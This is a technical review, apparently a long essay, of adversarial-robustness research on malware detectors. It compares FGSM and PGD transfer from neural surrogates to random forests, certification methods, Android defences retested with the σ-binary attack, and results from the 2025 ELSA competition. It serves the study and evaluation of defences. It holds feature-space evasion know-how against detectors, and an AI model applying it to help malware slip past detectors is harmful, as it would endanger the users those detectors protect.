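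A robustness certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given region changes a sample's label. *On Certifying Non-uniform Bound against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) had already shown how to certify regions with a different limit for each feature, for already trained networks. Erdemir and colleagues extended two certification methods to the constraint ‖Ω*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*. One uses linear programming to bound how far the network's output can move. The other, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input, with more noise in the features that have larger budgets, and takes the most common label.

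They applied both methods only to spam accounts, so the certificates don't cover malware. With an *ε* of 0.3, linear programming certified 34.7% of 1,000 accounts for the equal-budget network under an equal constraint, and 80.2% under a Mahalanobis constraint. The network was the same in both cases, so the increase comes from the change in constraint, not from a more robust model. It is more informative to compare the two networks under the equal constraint, where the network trained with a Mahalanobis budget had 43.0% of its accounts certified, compared with 34.7% for the equal-budget network.

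The three-feature classifier from earlier, with the score 2*a* − *b* + 0.5*c* − 1, shows why the radii are hard to compare. For the file that scores 1.5, an L2 certificate with equal weights has a radius of about 0.65. If *a* has a weight of 4 and the other features have a weight of 1, the radius *ε* rises to about 1.22. Although this radius is almost twice as large, the certificate covers a change to *a* alone only up to about 0.31. It therefore doesn't cover an attacker who lowers *a* by 0.5, whereas the equal-weight certificate does.

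*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) instead compares unequal certificates by the volume of the certified region. In the example, the unequal region has about 1.6 times the volume of the equal one but still leaves out that attacker. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) states its guarantee as an ordinary radius. That radius depends only on the feature with the least noise, so extra noise on other features doesn't enlarge it. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) gives a general method for converting equal-noise certificates into unequal ones by dividing each feature's change by its noise scale. These methods make unequal regions easier to certify, but choosing the region still requires knowledge of the attacker.

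### Later tests of the idea

Later work has not settled whether data-driven budgets help on Windows files, because the closest experiments tested different defences. Lobascio and colleagues trained a network on the same kind of 2,381 features, using FGSM with an equal budget for every feature. The detection rate rose from 88.5% to 91.6% on a test set that combined unaltered malware with files from the most effective attack. Most of the gain came from unaltered malware. Their figures imply that detection of the altered files rose only from about 97.0% to 97.7%, with little room for improvement because the files had been made to evade a different model. The implied false-positive rate rose from about 0.3% to 0.9%.

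*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) found almost no benefit from retraining on feature-space examples. A random forest detected 76.25% of altered Windows malware before retraining and 76.83% after retraining on PGD examples. Retraining on examples that satisfied known rules about the features gave 75.75%, whereas retraining on real altered files gave 95.24%. The feature-space perturbations were far smaller than the real ones and pointed in different directions. The study did not test unequal budgets, and it retrained a forest on examples computed for a neural network, so the result doesn't refute the EMBER experiment. It suggests that plausible-looking perturbations help little in training unless they resemble what attackers do.

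Masks can wrongly treat features as fixed. In the same study, the real attack changed many features that describe imported functions, which the EMBER mask would have ruled out. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) argues that attackers can change almost every static feature at least partly, and that the size of a change hardly matters to them as long as the malware works. Even a correct mask doesn't make a model safe. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) reports that attacks remained possible when the attacker could change as few as five randomly chosen features.

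Training on one realistic attack may also give very narrow protection. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) trained an Android malware-detection network on examples from an attack that produces working apps. The network detected 63.6% of the malware altered by that attack but only 0.3% of the malware altered by another. When trained on unrealistic feature-space examples, it detected 59.3% and 48.4%, respectively. A mask fitted to one family of attacks could fail in the same way. The EMBER experiment could not have revealed this, because all its test attacks changed the same three groups of features.

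*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) proposes setting budgets by what each change costs the attacker and what a successful evasion is worth. This directly addresses the gap between feature correlations and what an attacker can change, but it requires the defender to estimate the attacker's costs, total budget and gains.

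## Transfer from a neural network to a random forest

Alevcan and colleagues studied transfer directly, whereas Erdemir and colleagues' test on altered Windows files had measured it only incidentally. Alevcan's group computed FGSM and PGD attacks on a neural network and tried the resulting vectors on a random forest, which has no usable gradient. FGSM did better than PGD at every budget, but PGD had done better in Irawan and Atmajaya's white-box tests on linear Android detectors.

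Attacks were already known to transfer from one type of model to another. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that a decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the adversarial samples computed for a logistic regression model. Alevcan and colleagues add a comparison of two attacks on malware features. They also offer an explanation for the result, but their figures only partly support it.

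### The experiment

Alevcan and colleagues took 9,693 training samples and 1,195 test samples from EMBER's 2018 data, about half of them malware. They replaced the usual 2,381 features with 30, one of which is padding. The rest are summary features, such as the mean and maximum of the byte histogram, the number of strings, the file size and the number of imported libraries. They standardised the features, so the budgets are in standard deviations.

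The target was a random forest of 200 trees, which classified 88.2% of the unmodified test files correctly. The surrogate was a neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. It learned from the labels the forest assigned rather than the true labels, and reached an accuracy of 74.0%.

Alevcan and colleagues describe the attack as needing no access to the target, but an attacker needs the target's labels for thousands of files to train such a surrogate. *SoK*, a review of black-box attacks by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), gives malware as an example of a setting where the attacker may be unable to query the detector at all.

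The table shows the share of test files that the forest misclassified. The fifth column gives the average L2 length of PGD's perturbations as a share of FGSM's.

| Budget | FGSM | PGD | FGSM's lead | PGD's relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9% | 16.0% | 2.9 points | 0.842 |
| 0.02 | 23.2% | 19.7% | 3.5 points | 0.815 |
| 0.03 | 28.6% | 24.4% | 4.2 points | 0.801 |
| 0.05 | 32.1% | 27.8% | 4.3 points | 0.793 |
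| 0.075 | 38.9% | 32.5% | 6.4 points | 0.788 |
| 0.10 | 45.4% | 36.2% | 9.2 points | 0.782 |
| 0.15 | 52.9% | 43.7% | 9.2 points | 0.775 |
| 0.20 | 52.7% | 45.2% | 7.5 points | 0.770 |

FGSM peaks at 52.9% and PGD at 45.2%. The paper's column for FGSM's lead is labeled "percentage points" but contains relative differences. At a budget of 0.10, for example, it lists 20.3%, which is the 9.2-point lead divided by FGSM's rate of 45.4%. The average lead is 5.9 points, not 16.

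### What the success rate counts

Alevcan and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of all test files that the forest misclassifies after the attack. At a budget of 0.15, the forest's accuracy under FGSM is 47.1% and the success rate is the remaining 52.9%. The rate therefore includes the 11.8% of files that the forest got wrong before the attack. They report a success rate of 0% without an attack, but their definition would give 11.8%.

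Subtracting the forest's original 11.8% error rate makes the most difference at small budgets. At 0.01, FGSM added only 7.1 points of its 18.9% error rate, and PGD added 4.2 points of its 16.0%. If no misclassified file becomes correct, FGSM fooled the forest on about 8% of the files it had classified correctly, and PGD on about 5%. FGSM's lead over PGD stays at 2.9 points after the subtraction, so it grows relative to the smaller rates.

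The rate also counts benign files that the forest labels as malware. Since about half of the test files are malware, the accuracy and detection rate under FGSM at a budget of 0.15 imply that roughly half of the "successes" are these false positives. Tossing a coin to label each file would also give an overall error of about 50%.

FGSM still transfers better than PGD when only malware is counted. At the same budget, the forest's detection rate fell from 89.3% to 47.5% under FGSM and to 56.4% under PGD. If no previously missed malware became detectable, the attack success rates on originally detected malware are about 47% for FGSM and 37% for PGD.

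At a budget of 0.15, FGSM's lead over PGD is larger than chance would produce, at least for this pair of models. The 95% Wilson intervals run from 50.1% to 55.7% for FGSM and from 40.9% to 46.5% for PGD. At 0.01 the intervals overlap. Alevcan and colleagues report a *p*-value below 0.002 from a test that treats the eight budgets as eight observations. But all eight used the same files, forest and surrogate, so the test cannot show what would happen with a newly trained surrogate. They also report a *t*-statistic of 4.9 from what they call a two-sample test, but a two-sample test on the rates in their table gives about 1.0.

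### Did PGD overfit the surrogate?

Alevcan and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting. In their account, PGD's repeated steps follow the surrogate's decision boundary so closely that the perturbation fails on a model with a different boundary. FGSM takes one rough step, which works less well on the surrogate but transfers better.

The idea comes from image recognition. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) attacked one image classifier, the surrogate, and tested the altered images on others. FGSM fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of images and a second network on 28.2%. Iterative FGSM fooled the surrogate on every image but the second network on only 22.8%. The iterative attack was therefore stronger on the surrogate and weaker on the second network, as expected if it overfits to the surrogate.

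To see whether the malware experiment has the same pattern, one needs the success rates on the surrogate. Alevcan and colleagues don't tabulate them, but they do report a transfer score, defined as

transfer score = ASR on the target / ASR on the surrogate

Dividing the target's ASR by the transfer score therefore gives the surrogate's ASR. For FGSM, this is 66% at budgets of both 0.01 (0.189/0.287) and 0.15 (0.529/0.802). Across both attacks and all eight budgets, it is between 65.8% and 66.2%.

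A constant surrogate ASR of 66% is hard to believe. The surrogate misclassifies 26% of unmodified files, so a change of one hundredth of a standard deviation would have to add 40 points of error, and a change twenty times larger would have to add no more. A constant rate also contradicts the paper's text, where the surrogate's ASR rises with the budget. The transfer scores may come from dividing every target rate by one fixed number. If so, they are just the target rates rescaled, and FGSM's reported 19.4% advantage in average transfer score is its advantage in average ASR counted again.

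If the 66% figure is correct, PGD was no stronger than FGSM on the surrogate, which makes the overfitting explanation doubtful. If the figure is wrong, the published tables contain no evidence about the surrogate.

Even when calculated correctly, a transfer score is an awkward way to compare attacks because it can rise when an attack does worse on the surrogate. In the image example from Dong and colleagues, FGSM's score is 0.39 and iterative FGSM's is 0.23. FGSM's score is 71% higher, but its success rate on the target is only 24% higher. The score also divides two totals that may come from different samples, so it doesn't measure how many of the vectors that fooled the surrogate also fooled the target.

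The paper's resilience index, which combines accuracy, ASR and the response of a separate anomaly detector, doesn't settle which attack is weaker either. The index should be higher when the forest withstands an attack better. The reported values are 55 under FGSM and 50 under PGD, which would make FGSM the weaker attack. But putting the paper's figures into its formula gives about 47 under FGSM and 55 under PGD, which would make PGD the weaker one.

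### Smaller perturbations as an alternative explanation

PGD's perturbations were on average 21% shorter than FGSM's. PGD's ten steps could together move a feature to its limit, as FGSM's single step does, but if the feature's gradient changes sign along the way, PGD reverses direction and may leave the feature well inside the limit.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) warns that comparing single-step and multi-step perturbations is unfair unless their sizes are similar. At a budget of 0.15, PGD's perturbations were as long as FGSM's would be at a budget of about 0.116. Interpolating between the table's rows gives FGSM an error rate of about 47.8% at that smaller budget, and this rough correction for size reduces its lead over PGD from 9.2 points to 4.1. Over all eight budgets, the same correction reduces the average lead from 5.9 points to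 about 3, so size could account for around half of the difference. At the largest budget, size accounts for none of the difference, because FGSM's error rate had stopped rising.

The number of features an attack changes may matter more for a random forest than for other models. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found that small changes spread over almost all pixels easily fooled random forests on handwritten digits. One tree decided between 8 and 9 by whether a single pixel's value was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that changes nearly every pixel will probably cross a cut-off on every path through a tree. On DREBIN, where the attack could add at most 30 features, random forests were much more robust, because so few changes were very unlikely to affect every tree.

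Suppose a tree in the malware forest has a cut-off 0.12 standard deviations below a file's value for some feature. With a budget of 0.15, FGSM crosses the cut-off if it lowers that feature. PGD doesn't if it lowers it by only 0.10, however well its combined changes work against the surrogate. FGSM could therefore evade a forest more often than PGD just by moving more features further.

The two explanations overlap, because PGD's features may stop short precisely where the surrogate's boundary curves. Adding steps can help distinguish them, since more steps should reduce transfer if overfitting is to blame. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, found the opposite for image classifiers. At a fixed step size, iterative FGSM transferred better the more steps it took and eventually overtook FGSM. Transfer also rose with the L2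 length of the perturbation, though length alone couldn't explain the iterative attack's advantage. Dong and colleagues likewise showed that iteration need not reduce transfer. Adding momentum, which averages the gradient over successive steps, raised the iterative attack's success on the second network from 22.8% to 48.8%, and the attack still fooled the surrogate every time.

FGSM's better result is still valid, because both attacks had the same limit per feature and FGSM used more of it. But to support the paper's advice to test detectors with single-step attacks, which need little computation, the result must also hold for other models. Experiments on network traffic suggest that it often doesn't.

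### PGD wins on DNS traffic

*Evaluating White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Encrypted DGA and DNS Tunneling Detection* (Elizalde, AlSabeh and colleagues, 2026) covers malware that hides its communication in encrypted DNS requests, the lookups that turn website names into addresses. The detectors sorted traffic into two malicious and two benign classes using 16 features, such as packet sizes and counts. The surrogate again had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the target was a random forest with only five trees.

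PGD consistently succeeded more often than FGSM against the forest. Its success rate reached up to about 80% when the target class was ordinary benign web traffic, but levelled off at 30% to 35% when the target was benign encrypted DNS. These rates cover only malicious traffic and count an attempt as a success only if it produced the intended benign label. They therefore measure evasion more closely than the error rates of Alevcan and colleagues do, although they still include samples that the forest had already given that label before the attack.

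The different outcome may be partly because FGSM fooled the surrogate much less often than PGD, which left it fewer successful examples to transfer. With a budget of 0.3, PGD fooled the surrogate in 92.3% of cases when aiming for benign DNS and in 99.9% when aiming for web traffic, while FGSM managed only 39% and 18%. FGSM's success also did not rise steadily with the budget, which suggests that it was overshooting. PGD may also be better suited to reaching one particular class out of four because it can correct its course, whereas FGSM takes a single step that only has to move the sample away from its correct label.

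Elizalde and colleagues may not have compared FGSM and PGD under the same limit on total change. They say that they varied the budget by changing FGSM's step size and PGD's step size *per iteration*. Their formula for PGD caps the total change at the budget, but if the experiment didn't apply that cap, PGD could move features further than FGSM.

In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), PGD and FGSM reduced a random forest's accuracy by almost the same amount. The data also have 30 standardised features, which describe traffic from connected household and industrial devices. At the smallest budget, 0.01, PGD cut the surrogate network's accuracy to 85.4%, compared with 95.5% for FGSM. The random forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to 26.9% under PGD and 26.8% under FGSM, and larger budgets hardly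 changed it. Because the forest had already failed at the smallest budget, the test couldn't distinguish the attacks.

| | Alevcan and colleagues | Elizalde and colleagues | Raj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Windows programs | Encrypted DNS and web traffic | Device traffic |
| Trees in the forest | 200 | 5 | 100 or 200 |
| What counts against the forest | Any wrong label, benign files included | Malicious traffic given the chosen benign label | Any wrong label among 12 |
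| Stronger on the surrogate | Unclear | PGD | PGD |
| Stronger on the forest | FGSM | PGD | Neither |

All three studies edited feature vectors, and many of the edited vectors describe samples that could not exist. In the DNS study, no adversarial vector satisfied every rule that links the features. The most common violation was that client and server packets no longer added up to 16, the number of packets in each sample. Elizalde and colleagues also ran the attacks through an autoencoder, a network that learned to reconstruct normal traffic, to make the vectors more plausible. This reduced the average number of broken rules under PGD from about 5 to about 3.5, but it also removed most of PGD's advantage on the surrogate. When the target class was web traffic, PGD's success rate fell from 99.9% to 20.7%, about the same as FGSM's 20%.

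The Windows features are linked in similar ways. The mean of a byte histogram equals the file size divided by 256 if the histogram holds counts, and is fixed at 1/256 if it holds proportions, yet the attacks could change it independently. Alevcan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not turn any vector back into a program. Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, found that up to 80.3% of the adversarial examples from standard attacks broke the rules of network traffic, and that FGSM and PGD were poorly suited to such data because they alter every feature. It is therefore unclear whether FGSM or PGD would transfer better if only vectors that a real program could produce were counted.

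### What would settle the disagreement

The easiest step would be to publish, for every malware sample in the Windows experiment, whether each attack evaded the surrogate and whether it evaded the forest. These results would replace the doubtful transfer scores and show whether PGD really did better on the surrogate.

Recording success rates on both the surrogate and the forest after each PGD step would test the overfitting explanation. If it is right, success on the forest should peak and then fall while success on the surrogate keeps rising. Suya and colleagues make a related criticism of comparisons at a fixed number of steps, which is that some attacks succeed notably more often when they can run for longer. Testing the size explanation requires perturbations of equal length and a baseline that moves every feature by the full budget in a random direction. If random changes fool the forest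 nearly as often as FGSM does, FGSM's advantage has little to do with finding a direction that generalises.

Both experiments would also need several surrogates and several forests. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, tried adversarial digits from one neural network on 100 random forests. On average, 74% of the attempts succeeded, but the rate varied across examples with a standard deviation of 37 points. In another test, on colour photographs, they used two surrogate networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Among examples that fooled at least one target, the two surrogates led to the same outcome only 27% of the time. Alevcan and colleagues trained one surrogate and one forest from a single random seed, so a different seed might change or even reverse FGSM's lead.

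## Android defences tested again with a stronger attack

Adversarial training was the only defence that clearly helped in the early tests on yes/no features, but several of the attacks in those tests searched badly, so it was hard to tell how much of the protection was real. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attacked eight Android detectors from earlier research with σ-binary, a new method designed for yes/no features. Against the strongest detector, PAD-SMA, σ-binary succeeded 94.56% of the time. In earlier tests, gradient attacks on PAD-SMA had succeeded less than 16.55% of the time, even with no limit on the number of changes.

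The test apps come from MalScan, a collection of Android apps from 2011 to 2018. The detectors use the 10,000 most frequent DREBIN features that remain after removing strings that are trivial to change, such as package names. The attack is white-box.

### Eight detectors

All eight detectors contain a neural network that classifies the app. One has no defence and serves as the baseline.

Two other defences rely on adversarial training alone. AT-rFGSM trains on examples from iterative FGSM with random rounding, the method that had resisted attacks best in the Windows tests of Al-Dujaili and colleagues. AT-MaxMA trains on examples from a mixture of attacks.

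Four detectors leave the classifier without adversarial training and try to recognise manipulated inputs instead:

- DNN+ has an extra class for outliers.
- KDE estimates how unusual the activity in the network's last hidden layer is.
- DLA examines the activity in all the layers.
- ICNN has a separate network that inspects the feature vector itself.

PAD-SMA combines a classifier with an ICNN-type flagging model, both adversarially trained on a mixture of attacks.

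Against a detector with a flagging model, an attack has to meet two conditions:

*f*(*x*′) = benign and *g*(*x*′) ≤ *τ*

Here *f* is the classifier, *g* is the suspicion score from the flagging model, and *τ* is the score above which the detector flags an app. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi set *τ* so that it flagged about 5% of ordinary validation files. An oblivious attack tries to meet only the first condition, while an adaptive attack tries to meet both. Unless stated otherwise, flagged apps count as detected in the success rates below.

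### How many samples?

The paper describes 11,583 malicious and 11,613 benign apps, with a random 20% set aside for testing. That would leave about 2,300 malicious test apps, but the paper says the attacks used 3,104.

The published percentages fit the larger number, 3,104. PAD-SMA's success rate of 89.79% within 50 changes is 2,787 out of 3,104, but no whole number of apps out of 2,317 (a fifth of 11,583) gives that percentage. The other success rates in the same comparison also fit 3,104. The accuracies on unmodified files imply that about half of the test apps were malicious, so the test set must have contained roughly 6,100 apps. That is a fifth of about 30,700, which suggests that the experiment used a larger dataset than the paper describes. A test share of 26% instead of a fifth would also explain the size of the test set.

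With 3,104 samples, chance moves a success rate by less than two percentage points in either direction, so it does not explain the larger differences between these particular networks.

### Success at each budget

The table gives the adaptive attack's success rates in per cent. The last column gives the median number of features changed in successful attempts.

| Detector | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 | No limit | Median changes |
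|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.75 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 4 |
| KDE | 93.07 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 4 |
| DLA | 91.20 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 4 |
| DNN+ | 97.45 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 4 |
| ICNN | 94.75 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 4 |
| AT-rFGSM | 51.35 | 92.01 | 99.45 | 10 |
| AT-MaxMA | 23.32 | 65.17 | 96.62 | 30 |
| PAD-SMA | 36.34 | 89.79 | 94.56 | 13 |

A flagging model gave almost no protection without adversarial training. The attack evaded each of the four detectors of this kind more than 90% of the time within 10 changes, and every time within 20.

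Most of them also failed against the oblivious attack, which succeeded 91.75% of the time against KDE, 94.17% against DLA and 97.91% against ICNN. ICNN flagged 2.09% of the attacked malware, compared with 5.11% of the unmodified test files. The oblivious attack succeeded less often against DNN+, at 61.37%, but this advantage disappeared once the attack took the outlier class into account. PAD-SMA depended even more on the attacker's ignorance, since the oblivious attack had succeeded against it only 3.32% of the time.

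An attacker who knows every parameter of the classifier is unlikely to be unaware of the second model. The oblivious result is still useful as a minimum test, because a flagging model that fails it will also fail against an adaptive attack.

Adversarial training made the attack much less successful at small budgets. Within 10 changes, the attack succeeded against AT-MaxMA about a quarter as often as against the undefended network. Comparing ICNN with PAD-SMA also suggests that adversarial training helped. The two have similar designs and nearly equal false-positive rates (10.63% and 10.43%), but only PAD-SMA was adversarially trained. Within 10 changes, the attack succeeded 36.34% of the time against PAD-SMA and 94.75% against ICNN. PAD-SMA's advantage therefore can't come from flagging more files of every kind, which might explain the gains in some of the earlier defence experiments.

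### Ordinary PGD already broke the defences

Most of PAD-SMA's weakness was apparent without the new attack. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also ran three versions of PGD, which differ in the norm they use to scale each gradient step. None had a limit on the number of changes, so projection only kept each feature within its valid range. They also tried Mimicry, which uses no gradients and changes malware to resemble benign apps. The success rates are again in per cent.

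| Attack, no limit on changes | No defence | AT-rFGSM | AT-MaxMA | PAD-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry | 99.81 | 83.92 | 83.09 | 67.20 |
| PGD, L1 steps | 100.00 | 79.96 | 32.76 | 69.14 |
| PGD, L2 steps | 100.00 | 89.21 | 91.75 | 79.90 |
| PGD, max-norm steps | 100.00 | 85.47 | 84.09 | 75.52 |
| σ-binary | 100.00 | 99.45 | 96.62 | 94.56 |

PGD with L2 steps succeeded 79.90% of the time against PAD-SMA, about five times the maximum of 16.55% in the earlier evaluation. If the retested copy of PAD-SMA was as strong as the original, most of the gap between the two evaluations comes from running a familiar kind of attack more carefully, and only the last 15 points come from the new method.

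The AT-MaxMA column shows the risk of relying on one version of PGD. With L1 steps, the attack succeeded less than a third of the time, and AT-MaxMA looked far stronger than the other two defended networks. Changing only how the steps were scaled raised the attack's success rate to 91.75%.

### Why the earlier tests were too weak

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attribute the gap to three habits: stopping after only a few steps, using the same settings against every defence, and rounding fractional values carelessly. They isolated only the effect of rounding in an experiment, so nobody knows how much of the remaining gap comes from each of the other two.

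Rounding an attack's fractional output to yes/no values can severely weaken the attack. Different ways of rounding were tested on two existing attacks. Carlini–Wagner (CW) looks for the smallest perturbation in L2 distance, while σ-zero tries to change as few features as possible. The table compares the better of two older rounding methods with the paper's new one, which prioritises the changes that matter most.

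| Attack and rounding | No defence | AT-rFGSM | AT-MaxMA | PAD-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW, older rounding | 49.45 | 26.10 | 37.18 | 8.25 |
| CW, new rounding | 100.00 | 68.36 | 65.37 | 36.82 |
| σ-zero, older rounding | 94.88 | 78.64 | 81.31 | 69.91 |
| σ-zero, new rounding | 100.00 | 85.95 | 92.56 | 79.64 |

With the older rounding, CW seemed to fail on half of the malware even against a network with no defence. CW had no limit on changes, so that failure rate alone is reason to suspect the attack. In the same test, CW had a success rate of 8.25% against PAD-SMA, which would have seemed to confirm the defence's earlier reputation.

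Rounding affects CW most because CW spreads many small changes over the vector and stops just past the decision boundary, so rounding easily moves the result back across. PGD with L2 or max-norm steps goes further past the boundary, so more of its successes remain after rounding. CW was still a poor test of the defended networks with the new rounding. Its 36.82% against PAD-SMA is less than half of σ-zero's result, so the choice of attack mattered at least as much as the rounding.

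The number of steps is a more disputed explanation. *PAD* (2023), the paper that introduced PAD-SMA, reports that longer attacks did no better against the defence, and attributes this to a training method that makes the attacker's loss concave. A concave function has no lower peaks where an attack can get stuck, so more steps don't help once a gradient attack has reached the top.

But an attack can maximise its loss and still fail to find a vector that evades the detector. Against a detector with two models, the loss has to combine two aims, and the attacker chooses how to weight them. Suppose an attacker can reach only three vectors. The detector labels a vector malware if its malware score is above 0, and flags it if its suspicion score is above 1.

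| Vector | Malware score | Suspicion score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 1.4 | Flagged |
| B | −1 | 0.8 | Evades both models |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | Labelled malware |

An attack that minimises the malware score plus the suspicion score selects A, with a total of −0.6, and the detector flags it. Counting the suspicion score three times selects C, with a total of 1.1, and the classifier catches it. Only an intermediate weight, such as counting it twice, selects B. The search finds the exact optimum in each case, so extra steps would change nothing. A weight that suits one defence can therefore fail completely against another, and the right weight may vary from one app to the next.

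The concavity argument has a second gap. It applies to a smooth loss over fractional vectors, but the best fractional vector may not lead to the best yes/no vector. Either gap could make more steps appear useless even while evading vectors remained within reach, though neither paper tests whether the gaps explain the original result.

*PAD* acknowledges that its defence did not hold up against a strong version of Mimicry in the original evaluation. An attack without gradients should not outperform well-run gradient attacks on a model that the attacker knows completely, so this result suggested that the gradient attacks had missed some possible evasions. In the retest, all three versions of PGD did better than Mimicry against PAD-SMA, as expected.

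Two attempts to fix the weakness on the DREBIN dataset improved accuracy against the strong Mimicry attack but weakened ordinary detection, which *PAD* treats as the usual trade-off in adversarial training. Retraining with a heavier penalty raised accuracy against the attack to 85.27%, but the F1 score on the ordinary test set fell to 78.06%. Further training on Mimicry examples raised accuracy against the attack to 83.64%.

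### What the defences are still worth

The 94.56% success rate that makes PAD-SMA look almost as bad as no defence applies to an attacker who can change any number of features. If every feature could change freely, the attacker could copy the feature vector of a benign app. PAD-SMA accepts about 90% of benign apps, so there would always be a suitable vector to copy, and the best attack would succeed every time. But the copied vector would describe a harmless app, and no defence should be blamed for labelling it benign. Limits on individual features rule out some of these copies, but counting the changes can't show whether the modified app is still malware.

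The smaller budgets are easier to justify as a test. If MalScan's malicious apps have about as many features as DREBIN's (62 on average), 10 changes equal about a sixth of an app's feature count, and 50 changes equal most of it. Within 10 changes, the attack failed on 77% of the malware against AT-MaxMA, compared with 5% against the undefended network. The median successful attack needed 30 changes against AT-MaxMA and 4 against the undefended network. AT-MaxMA was therefore substantially more robust, even under the strongest attack in the comparison.

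The effect on a real attacker is less certain. If Gimenez and colleagues are right that attackers care little about the size of a change, 30 additions may be hardly more trouble than four. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi limited their study to feature space, so their counts don't measure the labour involved.

Which defence is most robust also depends on the budget. The paper rates PAD-SMA the most robust of the eight, but it beats AT-MaxMA only when the number of changes is unlimited, and then by 64 of the 3,104 samples. AT-MaxMA led by 13 points when the attacker could make up to 10 changes and by almost 25 at up to 50. It also needs less computation and has a slightly lower false-positive rate. AT-MaxMA therefore seems the better choice at any budget small enough to restrict the attacker meaningfully, unless the attacker is unaware of the flagging model.

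Both defences raise too many false alarms for ordinary use. AT-MaxMA wrongly labelled 9.61% of benign apps as malware and PAD-SMA 10.43%, compared with 6.45% for AT-rFGSM and 3.13% for the undefended network. Setting flagged apps aside instead of calling them malware lowers PAD-SMA's false-positive rate only to 7.86%, and someone then has to examine the 4.56% of files set aside.

Even the undefended network has a false-positive rate above the 1% that Arp and colleagues accepted for DREBIN. Meeting that limit would require higher detection thresholds, which would probably raise attack success rates at small budgets. AT-MaxMA and PAD-SMA would need the largest reductions in false positives.

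## The 2025 robust Android malware detection competition

Researchers usually test a defence on their own data with their own attack and threshold, which makes results hard to compare. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi say the lack of comprehensive evaluation frameworks limits understanding of robustness on binary features. A 2025 competition offered a common test. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues at the University of Cagliari organised it for ELSA, a European research network on secure and safe AI, and the final deadline was 4 April. It had separate tracks for attacks on feature vectors, attacks on real apps, and the gradual decline in detectors' performance as apps change.

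### One dataset, one attack and one limit on false alarms

The training data consisted of 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, with nine benign apps for every malicious one. The test data for the attack tracks contained 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to mid-2022. ELSA counted an app as malware if at least ten antivirus engines flagged it and as benign if none did. Leaving out the apps in between makes the task easier, but detectors also have to recognise malware newer than anything in their training data, which makes it harder.

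According to ELLIS's event notice, *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, every participant had to train on this dataset and run the organisers' evaluation code. In the feature-space track, that code attacked each model with budgets of 25, 50 and 100 changed features. Models needed a false-positive rate of at most 1% to qualify and were ranked by their detection rate at 100 changes.

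These rules remove several of the usual reasons that published results differ. All detection rates refer to the same 1,250 malicious apps, no team could choose a weak attack, and every team had the same 1% limit on false positives. But the models' false positive rates differed. Of 5,000 benign apps, the winner, DeepTrust, flagged 49, one short of the limit, while the runner-up, SecSVM, flagged 22. SecSVM's team could have lowered its detection threshold, which would have made the model somewhat harder to evade. DeepTrust's false positive rate may also exceed 1% on other apps, since its 95% confidence interval is about 0.7% to 1.3%.

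The shared attack is an evolutionary search that tries many sets of changes, keeps those that give the lowest malware score, and varies them. It can add and remove features, although some kinds may only be added. ELSA describes an attacker who knows the model, but the search described by Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues uses only the model's score. They call this the worst case, but an attacker who could inspect the model might do much better.

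### The feature-space results

The table gives percentages. The last column converts the result at 100 changes to an ASR, assuming that malware missed before the attack stays missed. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues tested the last four models themselves, outside the official competition.

| Detector | False positives | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes | ASR at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
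| DeepTrust | 0.98 | 78.3 | 43.3 | 33.8 | 19.9 | 74.6 |
| SecSVM | 0.44 | 75.4 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 5.4 | 92.8 |
| SVM-CB | 0.82 | 75.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 96.9 |
| C-PCT | 0.40 | 59.6 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 99.6 |
| DREBIN | 0.36 | 77.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| XGBoost | 0.12 | 73.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Random forest | 0.40 | 54.4 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 95.4 |
| wAdvNet | 0.44 | 75.5 | 17.0 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 94.3 |
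| SAdvNet | 1.70 | 80.2 | 47.0 | 26.6 | 12.4 | 84.5 |

DREBIN's linear classifier was among the best on unmodified malware, but with 25 feature changes it caught only 6 of the 1,250 apps. SecSVM, which is also linear, caught 187. Demontis and colleagues designed it to spread weight more evenly across features by keeping each weight within fixed limits during training. Changing one yes/no feature shifts a linear score by at most the absolute value of that feature's weight, so *K* changes can lower the score by at most *K* times the largest absolute weight. Limiting the weights reduces this maximum.

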